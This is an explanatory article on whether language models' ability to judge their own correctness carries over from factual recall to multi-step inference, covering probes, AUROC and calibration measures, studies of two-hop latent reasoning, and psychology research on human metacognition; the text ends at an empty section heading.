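# Does a language model's awareness of what it knows transfer to awareness of what it can infer?

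## What does it mean for self-knowledge to transfer, and how is it measured?

A language model, which is a program trained to continue text, can answer questions by recall or by inference. Recall is producing an answer stored from training, without deriving it. Asking in what year the South African politician Thabo Mbeki was born calls for recall, because arithmetic alone can't produce the answer. Inference is producing an answer by combining facts or carrying out several steps. For example, if Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, a model can work out from those numbers that she sold 72 altogether. Both questions come from test sets that Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave to six open models in *No Answer Needed*.

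A model has self-knowledge, in the sense used here, to the extent that it can tell which of its answers are or will be correct, whether it recalls or infers them. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Models often have a fair amount of self-knowledge about recall. Self-knowledge transfers if it also works for inference, or if training it on one kind of question improves it on the other. This matters in practice because designers use a model's confidence to decide when it should answer, look something up or pass the question on. A confidence signal that they checked only on trivia may fail without warning on a problem with several steps.

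### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. This product measures how likely the model is to write that answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that nothing in next-token training requires the two to match.

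Between the text and the next-token probabilities lies a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to predict something, in this case whether the answer is correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use about the simplest probe there is. They run a model on thousands of questions and save the activations from one layer at the last token of each question, before the model has written anything. Then they let it answer and mark the answers. The average activation for questions it got right, minus the average for questions it got wrong, gives a direction *w*. A new question with activation *h* gets the score

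$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score predicts success. The probe sits outside the model, so a good score shows that the activations contain information about success; it leaves open whether the model makes any use of that information. Researchers can also simply ask the model for a percentage.

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. It helps because everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next. Once it has written "24 in May", for example, it only has to add. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) contrasts this with implicit reasoning, where a model that knows A's father is B and B's teacher is C must name the teacher of A's father without writing any intermediate steps.

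### Ranking answers and getting the numbers right

A model's confidence can be good in two ways. It discriminates if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the actual success rates, so that about 70% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are right.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a plain meaning: take one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. For *n*₊ correct and *n*₋ wrong answers with confidences *c*,

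$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the *n* answers into *M* groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

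$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Now suppose a model answers four trivia questions and four reasoning questions, with the same four confidences in each set.

| Confidence | Trivia answer | Reasoning answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | right |
| 0.8 | right | wrong |
| 0.6 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.3 | wrong | right |

Each set allows four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. In trivia, the right answer has the higher confidence in all four, so AUROC is 1. In reasoning, the right answer at 0.9 has higher confidence than both wrong ones and the right answer at 0.3 has lower confidence than both, so AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Both sets have a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.5, so average overconfidence is 0.15 in each. Someone who compared only average overconfidence would wrongly conclude that the model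 judges its reasoning as well as its facts.

ECE may not show the difference between the two sets. With all four answers in one bin, it is 0.15 for both. With one answer per bin, it is 0.30 for trivia and 0.55 for reasoning. Brom and Weigang note that ECE depends on the binning and comes out too high when there are few items per bin, and this example is an extreme case of both faults.

ECE can also give a better score to the less useful model. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model A that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, and a model B that reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong, with 80% accuracy. Model A has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Model B's ECE works out at 0.16, and its AUROC is 1. Model B is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check by hand, because it reports lower confidence whenever it is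 wrong.

Studies of transfer therefore have to rely mainly on discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) also gives a technical reason: ECE makes sense only if the confidence is a probability on a meaningful scale, while AUROC needs only an ordering. This means we can use AUROC to compare a probe's raw score, which is not a probability, with a stated percentage.

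### Three meanings of transfer

"Self-knowledge transfers from recall to inference" can mean that a model is equally good at judging what it can recall and what it can infer, that one internal signal underlies both judgements, or that training one judgement improves the other. Each can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Equal skill is the easiest to test. The test compares a model's discrimination on recall questions with its discrimination on inference questions, asking for confidence in the same way and adjusting for any difference in accuracy. Equal scores would not show that a single ability lies behind both, because separate abilities can be equally strong, as when a person is equally good at chess and tennis.

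To test for a shared signal, researchers train a probe on recall questions alone, freeze it, and use it to score inference questions. The resulting AUROC means little without two reference points, which are chance (0.5) and the AUROC of a same-type probe trained on the target task, here inference questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues include both. They split each dataset into five parts, train one probe on four parts of TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and another on four parts of the target dataset, then test both on the target dataset's remaining part.

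Suppose the recall probe scores 0.58 on inference questions. If the probe trained on inference scores 0.60, a probe this simple can find hardly any signal about inference, and the experiment gives little evidence either way about whether the signal is shared. If it scores 0.85, the activations do hold a signal about inference and the recall probe misses most of it, which is evidence against a shared signal. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) knew of no work on whether one global mechanism or several local ones produce a model's judgements of itself when they wrote their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Probe experiments provide at least indirect evidence on this question.

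To test whether a training gain transfers, researchers can fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) to report accurate confidence about recall, and measure the accuracy of its confidence about inference before and after. Here too, comparing the model with one trained directly on inference shows how much of the possible gain carried over.

Two other changes can look like such a gain. First, the model may have become more accurate, which tends to raise AUROC by itself. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) guard against this by training on targets derived from how consistently the model answers, rather than on the correct answers. Accuracy changed by 0.01, with a confidence interval that included zero. Second, the model may have lowered its stated confidence in general.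 Before training, the stated confidences in their study clustered at values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. A model that learns to state lower numbers will look better calibrated on every task where it was overconfident, including tasks it never trained on. Subtracting 0.15 from every confidence in the table above removes the average overconfidence in both columns but leaves AUROC at 1 and 0.5.

Transfer also depends on the form of the judgement. Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to state its confidence in a single answer as a number did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training it to make that choice did not reliably improve its numerical confidence. If a study changes both the kind of question and the form of the judgement, researchers cannot tell which change prevented transfer.

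### When the model may reason

What a study can show depends partly on whether the model may reason before it judges itself. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), confidence given before any reasoning estimates P(correct | question), which is a prospective judgement. Confidence given afterwards estimates P(correct | question, reasoning, answer), which is a retrospective one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had already drawn this distinction, as one between "I know" and "this answer is true".

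The gap between prospective and retrospective estimates is wide for inference. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. The ideal prospective estimate is 0.6 every time, while the ideal retrospective estimate is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the four incorrect ones. A prospective estimate can therefore be perfect and still have a lower AUROC, because no one can tell from the question which attempts will fail. Finlay and colleagues therefore train the prospective estimate against the success rate over many attempts, and the retrospective estimate against the result of the single attempt being judged.

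These two points are the ends of a continuum. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write out solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and asked it at successive stages of each solution whether it could solve the problem. Its answers moved towards a firm yes or a firm no as the text grew. However, their curve tracks agreement with the model's own final verdict, so it shows that the answers became more certain but not whether they became more accurate.

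The other choice is whether the model may reason before it answers, which can greatly change the task. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning off and asked questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They kept a question only if the model got each fact in it right when asked separately. Three large models combined two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, but did so 100% of the time when the prompt stated the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a starker contrast. Every model completed a plain birth-year sentence correctly at least 99% of the time. On a two-step version, most stayed near random guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%.

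A model that is allowed to write "the director was Steven Spielberg" before answering is much more likely to answer correctly, so it should report higher confidence. A study with reasoning off therefore measures whether a model knows when it can combine facts without writing out the steps, and its result may not hold for the same model with reasoning on.

Reasoning can also affect recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that thinking before answering mainly helps a model reach facts it has stored but cannot produce directly. For example, a model that fails when asked where the band Oasis played its first show may succeed after writing down what it knows about the group's early days in Manchester. An experiment that allowed reasoning on the inference questions but not on the recall questions would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of question type. *Reasoning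 Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, so this design could easily make calibration look better on inference than on recall just because reasoning was allowed there.

### Unequal accuracy

Models are often less accurate on one kind of question than on the other, and that alone can make their self-knowledge look unequal across the two. Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that more of the answers on a harder task are guesses, and even an ideal judge cannot tell which guesses will be correct.

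A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. A model answers two-option questions, reporting a confidence of 1.0 when it knows the answer and 0.5 when it guesses. On 100 recall questions, it knows 80 answers and guesses the other 20, getting 10 of those right, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. On 100 inference questions, it knows 20 answers and guesses the other 80, getting 40 of those right. Its AUROC falls to 0.67, even though it reports its own state perfectly and is perfectly calibrated on both sets.

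Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) separates sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, from metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity at a given level of task performance. The standard measure of efficiency starts from *d*′, a score for how well someone tells two alternatives apart. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence, and efficiency is meta-*d*′ divided by the actual *d*′. A ratio of 1 is ideal, while a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is not reflected in the confidence.

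The ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, which an open-ended question such as "In what year was Mbeki born?" does not offer. Cacioli shows that applying the formula to open-ended answers gives a result near 1 by construction. He instead divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. This measure is defined for any task, but it does not remove the guessing problem. In the made-up case, it is 0.57 for recall and 0.18 for inference, even though the monitoring was identical.

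Even for people, there is no fully satisfactory way to correct measures of metacognition for task performance. Guggenmos analysed data from 6,912 participants and found no current measure independent of task performance. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures and reported many strong dependencies on it. Metacognitive sensitivity in two domains may also correlate only because performance in those domains does (*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*).

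Comparing AUROC between recall and inference questions is safer when the model has about the same accuracy on both sets and both have a similar spread of easy and hard items. Strong models can make this matching impossible. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one model answered all 108 forced-choice questions correctly, so AUROC could not be calculated because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

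## Why might judging recall and judging inference be different tasks?

Judging recall and judging inference may require different information, even when a model answers both kinds of question equally well. To judge recall, a model needs some sign that it has stored a fact and can retrieve it. Judging inference also requires it to estimate whether it will find the right steps, get each one right and combine the results.

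### What a model could consult about a fact

The familiarity of a name is a simple guide to whether a model can recall facts about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a few features from a very long list. Many features are active on only one recognisable kind of text.

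The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names on which it was active. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best of them distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. For instance, one was active on LeBron James and another on Wilson Brown, a fictitious player.

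Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features to see whether the model uses them. They added a multiple of a feature to the activations while the chat version of the model read a question, which is called steering. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous player. Turning up the known-name feature made it refuse slightly less often and make up an answer about Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-name feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in two larger models. These experiments show that the model's refusals partly depend on the signal, which a probe can't show.

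Still, a familiar name doesn't reliably show whether a model knows a particular fact. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych's *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) used a dataset of 3,669 names, and the smaller Gemma 2 model knew some facts but not others for 1,865 of them. They therefore trained probes to predict whether the model knew a fact, using the activations just before the missing fact, as in "The director of the movie Inception is". AUROC was about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 models they tested.

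That score probably makes the models look better than they are. A fact counted as known if more of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, so a model could "know" a fact and still get it wrong. Ferrando and colleagues instead separated right answers from wrong ones. They used a single feature of an older Gemma chat model, measured before it answered, and reached 0.73. A trained probe can use more information than a single feature provides, so the two scores are only loosely comparable.

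The probe's accuracy also depended on what came before the question. In the smaller model, it dropped from 0.82 to 0.79 after an unrelated sentence, and to 0.65 after a few other facts about the same name. The probe may therefore be less accurate during inference, when a model often writes down related facts before answering.

Ferrando and colleagues warn that the awareness they found may be specific to factual recall, and Tamoyan and colleagues leave questions that combine several facts to future work. Their caution makes sense because such a question may not include the name whose familiarity matters most. In "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", for example, that name is Stevie Wonder.

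### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that a solution takes *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and that a single failure spoils the answer. The chance of success is then

$$P(\text{correct})=p^{\,n}$$

If a model estimates its reliability at 0.98 per step when it is really 0.95, the error of 0.03 would hardly matter in a trivia quiz, where each question takes a single step. But over a problem with ten independent steps, the model's estimated chance of getting every step right would be 0.82 when the real chance is 0.60, an error of 0.22.

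An overestimate like this harms calibration. It leaves discrimination unchanged if all problems have the same number of steps, because *pⁿ* rises with *p*, but it can harm discrimination when problems differ in length. Three steps at 0.90 succeed 73% of the time and ten steps at 0.95 only 60% of the time, so a model that considered only its confidence in each step would wrongly rank the ten-step problem as more likely to succeed. To rank them correctly, it also has to estimate the number of steps, which judging single facts doesn't require.

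To judge whether it can infer an answer, a model also has to predict its own steps. For example, to judge whether it can give the running time of the best film of 2022, it must predict which film it will pick. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this by asking GPT-3 models to pick out their own continuation of a text from five options. On Wikipedia passages, the largest model chose correctly 26–31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the smaller ones did no better than chance. These models are long out of date, so the result mainly illustrates that a model can produce an answer without being able to predict it.

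But the steps in a real solution are not independent. Errors may cluster, since a model that misreads a problem may get every step wrong. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time, the whole solution is right 95% of the time when the errors always coincide, but only 50% of the time when they never do. A model would need to know how its errors cluster to do better than guess within that range.

A model may also notice a mistake and fix it. If it caught and fixed half of its errors, a step with a 0.95 chance of being right would effectively have a 0.975 chance, and the chance of getting ten steps right would be 0.78 instead of 0.60. A good estimate of the model's chance of success would have to include its skill at correcting its own mistakes.

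In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about factual questions, then gave the same model web search and had it check each fact it had written down. On one question set, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases when all these facts were correct and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On another, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. A gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain all of it. An early error therefore makes a later one more likely, but about a quarter to a third of the attempts with a false fact still ended in the right answer. The facts were mostly helpful associations, and an error in a strict derivation may be more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

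### When a model knows the facts but misses the answer

Even a short inference can fail in a way that recall cannot, because a model can know the facts it needs and still combine them incorrectly. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon, the link between the facts, the bridge. Suppose a model knows each fact with probability 0.9, independently, and combines them correctly 60% of the time when it knows both. A judge who considers only whether the model knows both facts would expect it to succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the actual probability is 0.81 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49.

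If the 60% applied to every question, this judge would be overconfident but would still rank questions correctly. The ranking gets worse when some combinations are easier than others. Suppose there are two equally common types of question, and the model combines the facts 90% of the time for one type and 30% for the other. The judge still gives 0.81 to all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Someone who also knew each question's type would reach 0.74.

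Combination does seem to vary in this way. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), an early study, looked for each hop separately inside the model. It tested whether describing the bridge indirectly made the model recall it internally (the first hop), and whether strengthening that recall made the model use its stored facts about the bridge (the second). For some types of relation, the study found the two-hop pathway in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first hop, and only the first hop improved as models grew.

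A model asked to combine two real facts may have seen the answer in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, to learn, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data covered 693 such linked pairs and included worked two-hop questions for 450 of them. On the other 243, the models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but performed at chance when they could not.

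Models did score above zero when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact was invented and the other real, for example when a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala and the question asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama 3 8B got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the real ones, and about 20% of the two-hop questions.

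Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model has to use the bridge in two ways. In training, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, but the two-hop question requires it to look up another fact about "Hay", and a form suited to the first use may not suit the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a mismatch of this kind in a small model trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned every fact but saw only some of them in two-hop questions. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was one of these, and always failed otherwise. Its lower layers formed the bridge correctly in both cases, but for facts it had seen only on their own, the upper layers had learned to output a finished answer and could not do the second lookup.

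A follow-up from November 2026, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), shows that the way a model stores a fact strongly affects whether it can use that fact in an inference. Shi taught three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who was the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled 97–100% of the new facts and correctly answered 86–91% of questions about the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state was, but they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Their accuracy on two-hop questions about the facts they had before the change was 51–55%. Shi then added a training objective that made the activations for "the country of citizenship of" the person resemble those the model has when it processes "Japan",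 and accuracy on the two-hop questions about new facts rose to 62–71%.

The table compares the success rate expected from the facts alone with the rate models achieve without writing out steps. The expected rate is the product of the rates for the two facts, which treats them as independent.

| Test | Suggested by the facts alone | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Balesni and colleagues: one invented fact, one real | about 0.64 | about 0.20 |
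| Shi: one changed fact, one real | 0.83–0.91 | about 0.30 |
| Detkov and colleagues: two real facts, both known | 1.00 | 0.37–0.64 |

A model could therefore judge its own recall perfectly and still misjudge whether it can answer these questions. In the last test, judging recall would not help it rank the questions, because it knows every fact in all of them. The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Shi also suggest that a model can recall two facts equally easily but be better at drawing inferences from one than from the other.

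Newer models do better. In *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year numbered 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and every model scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain than the others because it has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround and count any answer with visible reasoning as wrong.

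Accuracy on longer chains seems to fall faster than it would if each step succeeded independently. The best of the three models in the table combined two known facts 64% of the time. Four facts need three such combinations, so independent steps at that rate would make the model right 26% of the time. Detkov and colleagues found that none of the three exceeded 12%. Models can also fail to combine facts that they don't have to recall. With the facts in the prompt, the same models were right at least 94% of the time for chains of up to three facts, but at six, one fell to 29% and the other two to chance. In the two-step birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, where the prompt states all the facts, 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage over guessing.

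In all of these tests, the model has to answer without writing out steps. Writing down the bridge first removes much of this obstacle, but a long chain of steps is still hard to judge.

### What the two judgements could share

Some cues could work for any question, so a model may not need a separate estimate of each thing that can go wrong. If its probabilities are spread over many possible answers, it is probably unsure, whether the answers are birth years or sums. Obscure names and unusual wording may also make errors more likely in both recall and inference. If the model's confidence depended mostly on cues like these, a probe trained on recall should also predict success at inference.

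Familiarity with facts may even help predict whether a model can combine them, but the link is not dependable. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, the two-hop accuracy of Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, but that of Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. A wide spread of answers would not reveal every error either. In Shi's study, 25–56% of the errors after two kinds of fine-tuning were answers that named the bridge itself, such as "Japan" instead of its head of state, and a model could make this mistake while putting all its probability on one answer.

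Recall is also less simple than the contrast suggests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in a context like the original text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Models had particular trouble with rare facts and with questions that ran in the opposite direction to the original sentence. To judge its recall, a model must therefore estimate whether it can use what it has stored to answer the particular question, as it must with two-hop questions.

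Reasoning helps with recall too. Models trained to think before they answer used thinking to recover roughly 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning raised the score of the open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%. The gain on competition mathematics was far larger, from 25.9% to 80.9%, so the two kinds of question differ greatly in how much they depend on reasoning.

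Gekhman and colleagues traced the benefit for recall to two sources, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Greenblatt saw a similar effect on inference, where a meaningless count from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions from 46% to 60%. Too little computation before the answer thus seems to limit both recall and inference.

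The other source is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt contained the facts it had listed, but not the answer. This is recall by the definition used here, since the model had stored the name. But it takes several steps, and a false fact along the way can lead to a false answer.

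How much judging recall differs from judging inference may depend on whether the model can think before it answers. If it must answer a factual question at once, it may be able to judge whether it will be right mostly from how familiar the name and the fact are. If it can think first, it has to predict in advance how a search of uncertain length will go, with errors that may spread or get corrected, and this is much closer to judging whether it will solve a problem.

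## Do people who judge their memory well also judge their reasoning well?

In 1986, the psychologist Janet Metcalfe compared how well people predict what they will remember with how well they predict which problems they will solve. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) describes the experiment. People ranked trivia questions they could not answer at once, such as what the underground villains in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* are called, by how likely they were to remember the answers later. They also ranked a set of puzzles by how likely they were to solve them. The trivia rankings predicted fairly well which answers people would remember, but the puzzle rankings had no detectable relation to which puzzles they solved.

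The puzzles were insight problems, which require one idea that people tend to get suddenly or not at all. In a typical example, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver must say on which day they covered half of it (the 59th). Metcalfe's result therefore did not show whether people are unable to predict their success at reasoning in general or only at problems of this kind.

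### Routine problems and insight problems

To find out, Metcalfe and Wiebe gave 73 psychology students insight problems and exercises from a school algebra textbook, such as factoring *x*² + 6*x* + 9. Each student read problems of one kind until there were five that they could not solve on sight. They ranked the five by how likely they thought they were to solve each in four minutes, and gave a probability for each. Then they tried to solve them. Rankings could be scored only for the 48 students who solved some problems and failed others.

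The score was gamma, a correlation that looks at every pair made up of one solved and one unsolved problem. It is the share of pairs that the student ranked the right way round minus the share ranked the wrong way round. For a ranking without ties it is AUROC on a different scale:

$$\gamma = 2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1$$

Average gamma was 0.40 for algebra problems (an AUROC of 0.70). For insight problems it was 0.08 (an AUROC of 0.54), which is not reliably better than chance. With five problems, a student has only four or six pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, so a single student's score is too noisy to mean much, though the averages are still informative.

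In this respect, routine problems were more like Metcalfe's memory questions than like insight problems, though the comparison with memory is indirect because the 1987 experiment had no memory questions. The likeness may also arise because a student who sees *x*² + 6*x* + 9 recognises the type of exercise and knows whether they remember the method for it. Their forecast about algebra would then be largely a forecast about recall.

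The students were overconfident about both kinds of problem. They expected to solve 73% of the algebra exercises but solved 55%, and expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%. Metcalfe and Wiebe consider the evidence that overconfidence was worse for insight problems fairly weak. The difference in discrimination is clearer and matters more for transfer.

While they worked, the students also rated every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. On algebra problems, their ratings rose gradually during the last minute before a correct answer. On insight problems, they rose little until the answer came. In another experiment from 1986, Metcalfe had found that a gradual rise was more typical of wrong answers to insight problems. On 78% of the problems people solved, their ratings rose by at most one point out of ten before the solution. Later experiments have not always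 found that ratings differ between insight and other problems. Still, a growing sense of progress can precede a wrong answer, which is a reason for caution about the model that Fu and colleagues tested, whose judgments of whether it could solve a problem became firmer as its solution got longer.

Metcalfe and Wiebe also ranked the problems by the share of all students who solved them, and used this single ranking to predict each student's results. Each student's own results made up only about 2% of the ranking. Gamma was 0.60 for algebra and 0.77 for insight, or AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.89. Someone who knew only how hard each problem was for people in general could therefore predict a student's success better than the student could. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986), which Metcalfe and Wiebe cite, reports the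 same for memory.

Metcalfe and Wiebe conclude that the idea of privileged access to one's own chances was "overwhelmingly wrong in this experiment", which is a little too strong. The students did not have the results of 47 other people, and they might still have known something about themselves that the general ranking did not capture. Testing this would require checking whether a student's own forecast improves a prediction that already accounts for difficulty. Still, the experiment shows that a person can seem to have self-knowledge when they mostly know which problems are hard.

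### Is self-monitoring one ability?

Metcalfe and Wiebe compared averages over a group. Whether the people who judge their memory well are the same ones who judge their reasoning well is a separate matter, and it takes a correlation across people to settle it. The best evidence of this kind comes from *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, which gave 181 young adults in France four tasks with 40 questions each:

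- remembering which word had gone with another in a list they had just studied;
- answering general knowledge questions, such as which painter best represents Cubism;
- seeing which of two circles held more dots;
- reading a string such as 7A5N2 for one second, then giving the sum of its numbers followed by its letters (14AN).

Every question offered two answers, and people rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100%. The team then compared people's average confidence and metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for task performance, across tasks. The table gives the correlations, with two columns for efficiency because the team estimated it in two ways that gave very different results.

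| Pair of tasks | Average confidence | Efficiency, joint model | Efficiency, each person separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Word pairs and sums | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Dots and sums | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| General knowledge and sums | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

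People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others. This is a weak kind of generality, since a person can be confident on every task without being able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones on any of them. This shared confidence may partly reflect ability, not just temperament. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, adjusted the difficulty of two visual tasks so that all 138 participants got about 70% right, and found that the more confident people still tended to be the more able ones.

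The joint model found that the correlation in efficiency was reliably above zero for every pair of tasks except word pairs and dots. The pair closest to recall and inference is general knowledge and sums, which had a correlation of 0.41 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.65). Squaring 0.41 gives 0.17, so about a sixth of the variance in people's efficiency on one task was shared with the other. But the sums required little reasoning. Adding 7, 5 and 2 is easy, and many of the errors probably came from misreading or forgetting a string that was on the screen for one second.

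The correlations are also surprising if self-monitoring divides into memory, perception and reasoning. The two memory tasks correlated no more strongly with each other than either did with the sums, while the dot task correlated strongly with general knowledge. The team suggests that the shared ability may be judging how difficult a question is. Anyone can see that telling 49 dots from 50 is hard, and most people have some idea of which facts are obscure, but people differ in which word pairs they find hard to remember. This fits Metcalfe and Wiebe's finding that general difficulty predicts much of a person's success.

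The title's g factor is a single ability behind all the tasks, like the general intelligence that some psychologists see behind all mental tests. The main analysis estimates each correlation separately and does not test for such a factor. There is a simple check one can make on the published figures, though. If one factor produced all the correlations among four tasks, then

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

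With the tasks numbered as in the list, the joint model's estimates give 0.27, 0.11 and 0.30. These values differ, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a single factor.

Much therefore depends on whether the joint model can be trusted. When the team calculated each person's efficiency separately and then correlated the scores, only two of the six correlations stayed significant, and the one between general knowledge and sums fell to 0.12. The team attributed this to having only 40 questions per task. The joint model estimates all the scores and correlations together and gives less weight to noisy scores. In simulations, it came closer to the true correlations when there were 40 questions, and the two methods agreed when there were 400. This is a reasonable defence, but the team had registered a plan to use AUROC and switched to the joint model after collecting the data. They had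 a good reason to switch, because AUROC depends on task performance, but a replication with more questions would be more reassuring.

### How a real correlation can go missing

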